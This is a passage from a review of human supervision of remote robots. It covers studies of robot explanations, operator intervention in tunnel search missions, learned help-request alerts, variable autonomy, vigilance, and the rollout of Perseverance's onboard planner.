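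The table gives the effect of communication type as partial eta squared, the share of the variation that communication type explains after other measured factors are set aside. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large. The figures for the later experiment are calculated from its published test statistics.

| Measure | First experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Victims correctly marked | 0.02 (p = 0.73) | Part of the score below |
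| Situation awareness | 0.09 (p = 0.14) | 0.23 (p = 0.002) |
| Workload | 0.05 (p = 0.42) | 0.16 (p = 0.02) |
| Trust in the robot | No significant difference | 0.10 (p = 0.12) |

The first experiment found no clear benefit from explanations, but it was too small to rule one out. Chiou, Demir and colleagues chose the sample size to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06, yet an effect of 0.09 on situation awareness was not significant. When they compared pairs of groups, people whose robot gave its reasons without being asked drew more accurate maps than people trained to ask for them (p = 0.02), but did no better than people who received no explanations.

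Chiou, Demir and colleagues nevertheless favour a moderate number of explanations, based on a regression that related the results to the messages in each mission. Explanations were rare, and if the published coefficients refer to plain counts, the best number was about one answered "why" question per mission, not counting reasons the robot volunteered. The regression also predicts the fewest victims found when the robot sends a moderate number of unprompted messages, which counts against moderation. The researchers selected the regression's variables using the same data and treated each person's two missions as separate cases. The regression suggests what to test next, but it is weak evidence for a rule about how many explanations to give.

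The later experiment shows a much clearer benefit, though mostly from information about the robot's condition. The baseline group had significantly lower situation awareness than the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. Being able to question the robot therefore had no detectable benefit beyond that of the icons and map. The scoring also favoured the better-informed groups, because participants earned points for naming the cause of a stop, which those groups could learn by asking "Are you stuck?" or looking at an icon.

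Trust fell sharply in the second mission, when the robot stopped six times instead of two. That was a reasonable response to its lower reliability. The robot made no mistakes in the first experiment, so high trust was always appropriate and no one could show misplaced trust.

### How much to say about an underwater vehicle

The Heriot-Watt group tested explanations from MIRIAM, its chat assistant for underwater vehicles, on people who worked with such vehicles. In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) distinguished an explanation's completeness, meaning how many possible reasons it gave, from its soundness, meaning how much detail it gave about each reason.

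Twenty-one specialists, in three groups of seven, watched three videos of a mission in which an operator questioned MIRIAM. One group saw several detailed reasons, another saw only the most likely reason in detail, and the third saw several reasons in brief. For example, a brief reason is "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix", and the detailed version adds that the fix comes at the start of a survey and improves the data.

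| Explanation | Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, detailed | 5.31 | 77% |
| One reason, detailed | 5.00 | 68% |
| Several reasons, brief | 5.86 | 72% |

The brief list scored about 0.5 standard deviations above the detailed list and 0.7 above the single reason. Both differences were statistically significant, but the differences in trust were not. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that specialists found the extra detail redundant. The single reason may have scored lowest partly because MIRIAM changed its explanation in one video, which surprised people less if they had already seen the alternative.

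The specialists rated whether the explanations had helped them understand, but nobody tested whether their understanding had improved. The significance tests also appear to treat each person's ratings of the three videos as independent, the same weakness as in the second robot-proxy experiment. The group later acknowledged in *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) that mental models are difficult to measure and can be incomplete, contradictory and unstable.

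A later study, *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023), analysed responses from 238 members of the public to check whether explanations improved their understanding of a simulated inspection robot. Participants watched videos of the robot, which failed in five of the seven. They chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence, then read the robot's explanation and answered again.

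| What the explanation contained | Correct answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's goal only | Little change | Little change |
| What it could not do | Slightly worse, not significant | Little change |
| What it could not do, and the circumstances | Better | Higher |
| A history of its actions | Slightly worse, not significant | Higher |
| A history and the circumstances | Better | Higher |

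The published statistics imply that explanation style accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how much people's answers improved, 32% in confidence and 7% in trust. Trust was highest when the explanation included both history and circumstances.

The history on its own, which described how the robot had set off, slowed and stopped, made people more confident in their diagnosis but no more accurate. A team that had collected only confidence ratings would have judged this explanation a success.

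The gain from adding circumstances should be interpreted with some caution. In the low-battery video, the explanation mentioned that the robot was low on power, so a participant had only to find the matching answer on the list. The gain shows that people read and believed the explanation, but not that they could diagnose the next fault for themselves or would have noticed if the explanation had been wrong.

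### The case against explaining more

Reading an explanation takes attention away from other tasks. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators averaging about 2,590 flight hours. The aviators handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once, while automation sometimes took one over. A display that showed the automation's state and reasoning increased their workload (an effect of 0.35). They were better able to understand the situation and project it forward with a plainer display (an effect of 0.29).

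Other experiments did find benefits from transparency. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people choosing between uninhabited vehicles made faster, more accurate decisions and reported less workload when they could see more of the software's reasoning. In *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe tested 34 trained navigators supervising a ship's automatic collision avoidance. Transparency affected their situation awareness and performance but not their workload, and van de Merwe concludes in favour of it. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's earlier review of 17 articles, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2024), found gains in situation awareness in several experiments and mixed results in others.

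The difference may lie in the task. Someone choosing a vehicle can use the software's reasoning directly to make that choice, whereas the aviators had to attend to another display while handling four jobs. Vogl and colleagues suggest showing the reasoning on demand or only in certain phases of the work.

Showing explanations only on request gives operators less to attend to, but they have to recognise when they need one. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much of a vehicle-selection tool's reasoning to see. The tool was right 80% of the time. People asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions. They did so more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when the penalty for a mistake was higher. Their decisions were no more accurate with this choice than with a fixed display.

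Chiou, Demir and colleagues had a similar problem in their pilot tests, where most people never asked the robot anything. After being trained to start conversations, people asked more about where the robot was, but they didn't ask more "why" questions. A sensible compromise is for the robot to volunteer a one-line explanation when it departs from the plan and give details only when asked. This is close to the condition with the more accurate maps, but there is little evidence for it.

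**Misplaced confidence.** The history-only explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate, and a good explanation of bad advice can have a similar effect. Tatasciore and colleagues cite several experiments in which greater transparency made people more inclined to agree with automated advice, including advice they should have rejected. This is probably because people assume that someone has checked any reasons they are given.

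Putting a confidence level beside the advice may not solve this. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, labels of "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve accuracy, so MIRIAM's labels of medium and high confidence need their own test. Showing the evidence next to the reason is more promising. If the robot reports "Stopped for an obstacle 35 centimetres high" beside a photograph of bare ground, the operator can at least see that the reason may be wrong, but whether operators would then disagree with the robot needs testing.

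In the first Minecraft experiment, the robot explained detours that participants could often see for themselves on the video. Chiou, Demir and colleagues suspect this is one reason the explanations made so little difference. They also suggest that explanations matter more when the robot and the person might have different goals, as when a planner cancels a photograph a scientist wanted to save energy for an engineering test.

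Extra information also needs a clear use. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* found that it improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had expected it to help most when people had to choose a vehicle without one. The best guide to what a robot should explain is probably a log of what its operators have asked, like the one the Atacama observers kept.

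### From the simulator to a trained crew

Most of these participants were students or members of the public who spent an hour or two with an unfamiliar system, whereas a field crew works with one robot for months. Experienced operators may need less explanation, as the underwater specialists' ratings suggest, and may catch errors that a student would miss. They may also read explanations less carefully because they think they know the answer.

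Testing trained professionals is not enough to settle whether explanations help operators. Vogl and colleagues tested aviators and recommend a plain display by default, while van de Merwe tested navigators and recommends transparency. The operator's other duties may matter as much as experience.

Laboratory tests also leave out most of the time operators spend waiting. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* describes a more realistic design, in which 32 gamers and navigators supervised simulated ships. They watched for 5 or 30 minutes before they had to intervene, then had a critical window of 20 or 60 seconds to do so. An explanation that helps in a lively 20-minute game might not help someone who has watched an uneventful screen for half an hour.

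These experiments resemble delayed command even less. Scientists planning a rover's next day have hours, so they can easily read an extra paragraph, and the workload results probably matter less. But a mistaken belief can last much longer, as the Atacama scientists' belief about driving distance did.

The gap between confidence and correctness seems likely to carry over to the field, because it appeared in quite different tasks and does not depend on the details of any robot. The best number or length of explanations is much less likely to carry over, so a team needs to measure those with its own operators.

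### A test protocol

This protocol suits a team of 12 operators whose engineers can replay the robot's decisions. The numbers are examples, and the team should set its own before anyone sees the results.

1. Choose 24 real or simulated episodes whose causes the engineers have confirmed. Include sensible decisions, faults, and decisions that were reasonable but relied on bad data. Divide the episodes into two sets of 12, equally difficult.
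2. Produce an explanation of each episode with the tool under test. In three episodes of each set, replace it with a plausible wrong explanation that the telemetry contradicts.
3. Prepare the comparison condition, which has the same telemetry and a factual summary of about the same length, but no reason. This prevents the extra text alone from accounting for a difference.
4. Have each operator work through one set with explanations and the other with summaries. Divide the operators into four groups of three, so that each set appears in each condition and each condition comes first equally often.
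5. Warn everyone that the explanations may contain mistakes, without telling them how many. Afterwards, reveal the wrong ones so that nobody keeps a false belief about the robot.
6. Record the answers, the time taken and the operator's confidence for each episode. Ask for workload ratings after each set.

For the invented rover that stopped after 22 metres because it mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the questions might be:

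| Question | Answer that scores |
|---|---|
| Why did the rover stop? | It measured an obstacle above its height limit |
| Does the photograph support that measurement? | No, it shows only a shadow |
| Would it have continued on a gentler slope? | No |
| What will it do if we send the same plan at the same time tomorrow? | Probably stop again |
| What should we send instead? | A route past the shadow, with no detour for the slope |
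| How sure are you of the cause, from 0 to 100%? | Compared with the share of causes the operator gets right |

For live supervision, the team should play the episodes at normal speed, give operators their usual second task, and freeze the screen to ask what the robot will do in the next 30 seconds. Some episodes should begin with a long quiet stretch.

The explanations pass if they meet all of these conditions:

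- Operators identify the cause at least 15 percentage points more often in the nine episodes per set with correct explanations, and the 95% confidence interval for the average improvement lies above zero.
- They reject at least 80% of the wrong explanations.
- Their confidence does not rise by more than their accuracy.
- The median time per episode rises by no more than two minutes.

Suppose the operators find the cause in 65 of 108 episodes with summaries (60%) and 84 of 108 with explanations (78%). The average improvement is 17.6 points. If the standard deviation of the 12 individual improvements is 20 points, the 95% interval is

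17.6 ± 2.20 × 20 / √12, or about 5 to 30 points.

The explanations meet the first condition, but the tool fails if the operators reject only 23 of the 36 wrong explanations (64%), because they needed to reject 29. The team might then put the relevant sensor reading and photograph beside each stated reason and repeat the test with new episodes. It should also compare the operators who saw the explanations before the summaries with those who saw them after. If the first group did unusually well with the summaries, they may have learned something lasting about the robot from the explanations, and simply comparing results with explanations to results with summaries would understate the benefit.

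## Deciding when to intervene during live supervision

In live supervision, the operator follows the robot on a map over an intermittent link and can redirect it at any moment. Intervening too late can result in losing the robot, but intervening too often takes up the operator's time and can stop the robot from doing something sensible.

### What trouble looks like on the screen

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* describes the interface that CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, uses to supervise its tunnel robots. A three-dimensional map in the centre shows the robot's position and planned path, and grows as the robot explores. Other panels show camera images, the robot's task list, and problems such as a poor connection.

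When a robot is stuck, its marker stays in one place and the map stops growing. If the robot is going back and forth, the marker turns round at a junction, retraces its path and turns again. Re-exploring known ground is probably the hardest problem to notice, because the marker moves smoothly and the pictures look normal. The main sign is that the map isn't growing.

All of this can also be sensible behaviour. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, explain that CSIRO's robots sometimes drive back towards the base to exchange data or because their batteries are low. A robot may also cross ground that another robot has mapped, to finish a branch the other left unexplored.

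| On the screen | Possible trouble | Possible good reason | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker does not move | A caught track or a motor fault | The robot is calculating a path, or the link is late | The time of the last message and the state of the motors |
| The robot goes back and forth at a gap | The software keeps changing its choice | The robot is trying a better angle | Whether each attempt gets further |
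| The robot drives through a mapped tunnel | It has chosen known ground over new | It is taking data home or heading for an unfinished branch | Its current task and destination |

Real faults can look harmless too. One operator in Robinson and colleagues' study described a robot that squeezed past an obstruction and then stopped because its software had not generated another task. An operator also complained that the only way to learn of a motor fault was to check on the robot and see that it hadn't moved.

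### Sixteen search missions

In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US competition that ended in 2021, teams of robots searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for dummies representing survivors and objects such as backpacks. CSIRO's team tied for the top score and came second on the tie-break. Robinson and colleagues then studied 16 missions modelled on the competition to find out how much the operator contributed.

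In four earlier cave missions, the team's operators steered by hand for less than 9 minutes in total, mainly to send robots into new areas, which led to two extra finds. The robots seemed to need so little help that the researchers designed a direct comparison.

For the other 12 missions, two expert operators supervised three or four robots on an outdoor course in Brisbane. On each of three layouts, each operator ran a 30-minute mission with full control of the robots, then one in which they had to let the robots operate alone. The operators checked the robots' detections in both, so even the "autonomous" missions involved a person. Each of the 16 objects on a layout scored a point if its reported position was within 5 metres of the true one.

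| Layout and operator | Found when the operator could intervene | Found when the robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Layout 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Layout 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Layout 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Layout 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Layout 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Layout 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the autonomous total as 81, which apparently includes two objects that the robots found after time had run out.

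One pair of missions accounts for 7 of the 11 extra finds. An added obstacle had narrowed a passage on layout 2, and the robots exploring alone could not easily get into the area beyond it. In the matching mission, the operator's interventions got the robots through. Across the other five pairs, the totals were 76 with operators and 72 without, so the operators' help made little difference elsewhere.

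Most of the operators' help was light. For 70% of the mission time, the robots worked autonomously on tasks or priority areas that the operators had set, and the operators used the joystick for only about two minutes per mission. The supervised robots covered about 11% more ground in total.

Directing robots delayed the operators' other work. When operators could intervene, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection and another 1 minute 41 seconds to report it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds in the autonomous missions. In one supervised mission, a robot detected the survivor dummy after 43 seconds, but the operator did not review the image until more than ten minutes later. The study design may explain part of the difference, because the autonomous mission always came second, when the operator had just searched the same layout, and its rules did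 not let operators correct a detection before reporting it.

The operators also found intervening significantly more demanding, and they did not always intervene for good reasons. One felt more inclined to step in after a bad morning with the robots. Another recalled an earlier cave run in which operators took over because they did not trust the autonomy, then rolled and damaged the robots. The 12 missions had two safety events when operators could intervene and three when they could not, too few to show whether intervention made the robots safer.

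Watching the autonomous missions made the operators less inclined to interfere. One operator concluded that you should "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". The operators still could not always tell what the robots were trying to do, even when the robots did well.

The comparison covers two experts on one site, where safety staff walked beside the robots and radio relays were already in place. A crew working in a real tunnel would have a worse radio link and nobody beside the robots to press a stop button.

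### When an interruption is worth its cost

A simple comparison can help an operator decide. Intervene if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the robot will fail if left alone, L is the loss that intervening would avoid, and C is the cost of interrupting. All the losses and costs need the same unit, such as minutes of exploration. L includes only what the intervention can really save, so if an operator's waypoints free a stuck robot half the time, L is half the loss.

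Suppose a robot has stood in a narrow gap for 20 seconds. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that it will not get out by itself, which would set exploration back 10 minutes. Steering it through with the joystick would set exploration back 4 minutes, counting the effect of leaving the other robots without direction and images unchecked. Placing a waypoint beyond the gap would set it back 1 minute.

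The expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3 minutes, which justifies the waypoint but not the joystick. The break-even probability, C/L, is 10% for the waypoint and 40% for the joystick. If the waypoint fails and the robot is still there after three more attempts, the operator might raise p to 60%. The expected loss is then 6 minutes, which justifies the joystick.

Steering a robot by joystick disrupts an operator's work more when there are more robots to supervise. "As soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else," said an operator in Robinson and colleagues' study. Setting waypoints and priority areas lets an operator act on weaker evidence while still doing the rest of the job.

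If the robot is merely stuck, the operator can often wait. Waiting another 20 seconds loses 20 seconds of exploration and may show whether the robot can free itself. A delayed image is another reason to wait, because the robot may already have moved on.

A robot heading for a drop is different, because the command must arrive before the fall. The rule then becomes

p × q × L > C

where q is the probability that the command arrives in time. Suppose a fall would cost 60 minutes of the robot's work and an unnecessary stop would cost 1. Close to the edge, the operator sees a 10% chance of a fall, but a stop command has only a 10% chance of arriving in time. The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.1 × 60 = 0.6 minutes, so the command is no longer worth sending. Half a minute earlier, the danger looked like only 3%, but the command had a 90% chance of arriving. The expected saving then was about 1.6 minutes,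 which was worth the cost.

With a slow link, the operator has to act on weaker evidence and accept more unnecessary stops. If that still leaves too little time to intervene, the robot needs its own rule for stopping at drops.

**Uncertainty about the reason.** Suppose a robot turns back into a tunnel it has already mapped. The operator thinks it is equally likely to be re-exploring the tunnel, which would waste 6 minutes, or carrying data back to the base. Redirecting the robot would take 1 minute, plus another 8 if the data arrive late as a result. Looking up its current task would take half a minute.

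| Choice | Minutes lost if the robot is re-exploring | Minutes lost if it is carrying data home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Redirect it at once | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Look up the task, then decide | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

On average, redirecting the robot at once is worse than doing nothing. Looking up the reason for the robot's behavior first saves 2 minutes compared with leaving it alone, and would remain the best choice even if the check took up to 2.5 minutes. If the check takes half a minute, redirecting at once is best only when the operator is more than about 94% sure that the robot is re-exploring.

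A one-line reason beside the robot on the map would make that check almost instant. "Returning to upload, 2 minutes left" would settle the case above. For the robot in the gap, "third attempt, next route in 20 seconds" would help the operator estimate p and decide whether to wait. The map should still show how the robot is moving, in case the reason is wrong.

A crew can work through common cases beforehand and agree on simple limits, such as placing a waypoint after two failed attempts, because nobody in a tunnel will calculate these products while a robot is sliding.

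### How experience changes the timing

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* reports how 27 people decided when to intervene. Eleven were novices, 11 had some background in robotics or AI, and 5 were experienced. Each watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once in each by placing a waypoint. The researchers built a failure into every run and defined the right moment to intervene as 10 seconds after the robot got stuck. They continued the simulation from each waypoint to see how much ground the robot would have covered.

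Novices stepped in significantly earlier than other operators, usually because the robot had paused or come close to a wall. Experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover. They also placed waypoints that led it away from trouble, while less experienced operators sometimes sent it into the same narrow tunnel or on an unnecessary detour.

After a novice intervened, the robot did not cover significantly more ground than it would have alone (p = 0.13). The intermediate and experienced groups did better than both the novices and the robot alone. Novices probably overestimated the rule's p, and their waypoints also avoided less of the loss.

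In one of the tunnels, the robot did better on its own than with human help. It explored well until near the end, then chose a long tunnel it had already covered over a short unexplored one. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. Most of the others had presumably used their one intervention earlier, when the robot was doing fine, or had seen nothing wrong because it was moving normally.

Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who answered the question, average confidence was 7.0 out of 10 for novices, 4.2 for the intermediate group and 6.8 for experienced operators.

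Almost everyone said they would help a robot that asked, and most preferred being asked to having to notice the problem themselves. Novices seemed particularly keen to be asked, though the difference between the groups was not significant.

The timing results are less certain than they look because only five participants were experienced, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four runs as independent. Participants could also intervene only once, so they could not correct an early mistake as they could in the field.

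### Teaching a robot when to ask

The simplest way to decide when a robot should ask for help is to set a fixed threshold. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) used a rule that sent an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or when the explored area had not grown for 10 seconds. This kind of rule is easy to understand, but it interrupts the operator whenever a robot pauses to plan or crosses known ground for a good reason. It also doesn't account for whether a person could do anything useful.

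Jiang and colleagues had software learn when to ask a supervisor to intervene from 134 simulated missions, using data from the study of 27 supervisors and a model of how they placed waypoints. At each step, the software either lets the robot carry on or asks for help, based on the robot's recent speed, movement and explored area, the time since the last alert, and a small map of nearby obstacles. One part of the software's network estimates how much progress the robot will make alone, and another estimates how helpful an intervention would be. These estimates roughly correspond to p and L in the rule above.

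The method is reinforcement learning, in which software learns which choices lead to the highest total reward.

| What happens | Reward |
|---|---|
| The explored area grows during a step | +1 |
| The explored area does not grow | −1 |
| The robot asks, a person helps, and the explored area grows by Δ | 1 + 10 / (1 + e^−Δ) |
| The robot asks and a person helps, but the area does not grow | −1 |
| The robot asks, nobody helps, and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
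| The robot asks, nobody helps, and it stays stuck | +1 |

From these rewards, the software estimates the value Q of each choice:

Q(z, a) ≈ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(z′, a′)

Here z is the network's summary of the recent past, a is the choice to ask or carry on, and r₀ to rₙ₋₁ are the rewards over the next n steps. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The last term is the value of the best choice after those steps, when the summary is z′. The robot asks when asking has the higher value. The software learned only from recorded missions, so the training also penalised high value estimates for choices that were rare in the recordings.

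A successful request earns at least 6 points for any growth after the intervention, even if the robot would have made the same progress alone. A small gain also earns almost as much as a large one. If Δ is in square metres, a gain of 3 earns about 10.5 points and a gain of 30 earns 11. Jiang and colleagues did, however, test whether help made a difference by replaying 40 situations with and without it. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

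In simulated missions with expert-like helpers, the robot explored an average of 232 square metres with the learned alerts and 199 with the fixed threshold. With novice-like helpers, the averages were 217 and 190. A simpler learning method that did not plan ahead averaged 224 with expert-like helpers and 206 with novice-like helpers, so much of the gain came from learning when help was useful rather than from planning ahead.

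Jiang and colleagues then tested the alerts with a real Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised it outdoors in three 10-minute sessions, one with each kind of alert, in random order. They also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch it all the time.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed threshold | Learned alerts |
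|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Time to recover after an alert (s) | None | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

With the learned alerts, people explored significantly more and reported significantly less workload than in either of the other sessions. Recovery time and trust did not differ significantly. Multiplying the averages gives roughly nine unproductive alerts per session with the fixed threshold and four with the learned alerts.

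People rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the fixed threshold kept people's trust because it reacted to signs they could see, such as the robot stopping. A learned alert may come while the robot still seems to be doing well, so it probably needs a short explanation more than a fixed one does.

The trial gives good evidence that well-timed alerts help busy novices, at least on that course. It is less clear whether they help experts, because the simulated experts were models that responded to every alert immediately. The logs were also not detailed enough to compare types of failure. A team with no training data could start with a fixed threshold and raise it if most alerts are unnecessary.

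### Shifting between manual control and autonomy

Many emergency robots still have no autonomy. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day exercise with KHG, the organisation that Germany's nuclear industry set up to respond to accidents. The researchers took part as trainee operators. KHG's robots are entirely manual, and its staff want reliable, simple machines and are cautious about new technology.

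In the main mission, the trainees drove a tracked robot with an arm to a mock-up of a contaminated room. They opened the door with a wire loop on the arm, drove up a steep ramp, found an object the size of an AA battery and placed it in a shielded container. Then they did most of these steps in reverse order. A smaller robot followed to give them an outside view of the first.

The mission took about 65 minutes on average. Two of the three trainees needed extra help, and someone standing near the robot had to guide the operator in getting it out, which might not be possible in a real accident. The trainees made many unnecessary movements as they tired. Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues conclude that the operator's attention limited performance most, because one person had to understand the scene through narrow camera views while controlling the robot and its arm.

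They recommend variable autonomy, which lets control shift between the person and the robot during the task. For example, the robot could drive itself down a clear corridor while the operator studies the pictures, and the operator could take over at the door. This would also let cautious organisations introduce autonomy gradually. The exercise is good evidence of the burden of manual control, but it did not test variable autonomy.

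In *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) had twelve people use a real robot to search three areas of an office building for stuffed animals that represented victims. The participants sketched what they found on a floor plan. They worked in three ways: with manual control only, with a button for switching between manual and autonomous driving, and with the same button plus software that could also make the switch.

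| Average per person | Manual only | Operator switches | Operator or software switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the search (s) | 366 | 328 | 350 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Number of switches | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |

When only the operator could switch, people finished about 10% sooner than with manual control and found the work easier. Both differences were significant. When the software could also switch, completion time did not differ significantly from either of the other methods.

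The software compared the robot's speed with the speed that an ideal planner would recommend for reaching the goal. It smoothed the shortfall so that a brief pause would not trigger a switch:

Eₜ = 0.06eₜ + 0.94Eₜ₋₁

where eₜ is the current shortfall and Eₜ the smoothed one. When Eₜ reached roughly 0.07 metres per second, the software changed the mode, unless the robot was reversing, which suggested that someone was backing out of trouble.

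In an earlier simulation, operators finished faster when software could switch the robot to autonomous driving. But the same 16 people had done the comparison runs seven months before, so practice may explain part of the improvement. In a later test in a real building, operators sometimes drove closer to a hazard sign to read it. The software detected a lack of progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the operator switched back, which Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin call a "conflict for control". Operators whose software switched more often also took longer, but it may have switched more because they were already struggling.

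Measured speed could not show why the operator had slowed down, just as a map marker often cannot show why a robot has slowed down. For now, the evidence favours letting the operator choose the mode and having the robot ask for help. If software can take control by itself, the operator needs a way to keep control long enough to finish a manoeuvre.

### Attention during long watches

All of this assumes that the operator is paying attention. *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* describes Norman Mackworth's experiments, in which people watching a simulated radar display for rare signals became markedly worse at detecting them within 30 minutes. Many laboratory studies have since found the same decline.

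There is much less evidence from real work. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts only four real-world studies, including two of radar operators. One of those two found a decline after 30 minutes among people searching for submarines and after 45 minutes among those searching for aircraft. The other found no decline among 16 operators. These results don't establish a particular minute at which a tunnel crew's attention will fail, but a 60-minute mission is long enough for a decline to be plausible.

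Very reliable robots may make it harder to decide when to intervene. According to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, people who supervise automation that rarely fails can lose track of what it is doing. When it does fail, they may struggle to find the cause and choose a remedy. An operator who has just looked up from another task would therefore benefit from an alert that shows the robot's path over the last minute as well as its present position.

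A stuck robot may also attract less attention than a working one. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) tracked the eyes of 12 people as they watched eight minutes of recorded video from two household robots at once. People looked across at the other robot more often than expected when that robot was handling something, and less often when it was idle or just driving. One person said they got bored when a robot was stuck, then paid attention again when it seemed to find a new object.

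These people had no experience of the work and could not intervene, and they had been told to talk to the robots, which may have affected where they looked. But the pattern is worrying for anyone supervising several robots, because a robot that has stopped may need help when nobody is looking at it. An audible alert would catch some of these cases. The robot also needs a fallback if no one responds, such as backing up to the last place where it had a good link and waiting there.

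## Introducing more autonomy into a running operation

Giving a working robot more autonomy changes what its operators need to know, often while they are busy running it. Until Perseverance's onboard planner took over the daily schedule in October 2023, the plan that operators approved was a good guide to what the rover had done. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that execution normally "only minimally deviates from the plan".

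*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes how the team introduced a new planner without interrupting the rover's work. The planner was meant to deviate whenever that saved time or energy.

### Deciding what to hand over

The team called its three stages "crawl, walk, run". The "crawl" stage covered the exercises and trials before routine use. In the "walk" stage, the planner could change when activities ran but had to keep their order. In the "run" stage, it could also reorder them and add optional ones.

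The project had aimed to start using the planner 90 days after landing, in May 2021, but missed that goal by more than two years. The delay gave the engineers real plans to test with. They did most of the software testing for the first release in spring 2022, when they had over a year of plans that had already run on Mars and could convert them to see what the planner did with them. Parjan and Gaines report that 32 groups of tests covered 154 requirements.

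Parjan and Gaines argue that the planner could succeed only if operators trusted it, and that thorough testing builds that trust. Testing can give operators good reason to believe that the software will keep the rover safe, but it doesn't help them judge whether a particular schedule was sensible.

A working group listed everything operators could do under the old timetable method and looked for anything the new method could not handle. A serious gap would have forced the mission to keep both methods indefinitely, with two sets of training, procedures for switching between methods, and more chances to send a wrong command. The group fixed each gap only well enough for daily use.

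The team also left some finished functions switched off, including expanding activities, switch groups and the planner's own handling of preferred start times. Testing and supporting them would have taken more work than they were worth. This probably also helped operators, who had fewer possible explanations to consider when a schedule looked odd.

Some of the rover's hardware did not suit a flexible schedule. Switching the heater on the sample-handling arm puts extra load on the arm, so operators have to force the rover to stay awake through several activities in a row. Waldram also says that SHERLOC, a spectrometer with a narrow temperature range, tolerates flexible heating poorly. Chien, however, cites SHERLOC as an example of better science under the planner, because the rover can delay the heating on a warm day and measure closer to the ideal temperature. Both accounts can be true if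 operators give the planner limited freedom over this instrument.

### From tabletop exercises to a full day on Mars

| Date | Step | What the planner controlled |
|---|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | Two exercises with the rover's twin on Earth | Observations, then also a drive |
| April to September 2023 | Tabletop exercises | Nothing; people practised with the ground tools |
| May to July 2023 | Three trials on Mars | About 30 minutes at first, a whole sol by the third |
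| 2 to 14 August 2023 | Full rehearsal with the twin | Two simulated sols |
| 25 August 2023 | Operators start planning with constraints | Nothing yet on Mars |
| 5 October 2023 | First stage of routine use | Start times, heating and sleep |
| Expected in spring 2024 | Second stage | Also the order of activities, and whether optional ones run |

In the tabletop exercises, people planned invented sols with the ground scheduling tools but did not run the resulting plans on flight software. In the first exercise, they practised writing constraints for three kinds of plan. Later exercises covered a three-sol plan with most of the instruments, a day of rock sampling, and switching from the old method to the new one and back.

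The twin is a nearly identical rover at JPL. In November 2022, a team wrote a plan, ran it on the twin, studied the data and held a second planning session. The August 2023 rehearsal was much more realistic. It had normal staffing and deadlines, and each simulated sol supplied the starting conditions for the next. Staff had to rehearse on their "off days" from the real mission. Waldram says JPL's Mars teams rarely, if ever, attempt such a rehearsal during operations.

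The rehearsal met all its listed objectives except heating that continued from one plan into the next, which only partly worked. One training objective was for staff to understand what the planner was doing on board and how to interpret the resulting data. Waldram marks this objective as met but does not describe any test of staff understanding.

In the first Mars trial, the planner controlled the rover for about half an hour. It scheduled dummy activities that moved no mechanisms, started some early or late, and aborted some that ran too long. The engineers also practised deactivating the plan before the planner controlled anything valuable. The second trial added communications, heating, sleeping and waking. The third lasted a whole sol and included real scientific and engineering work.

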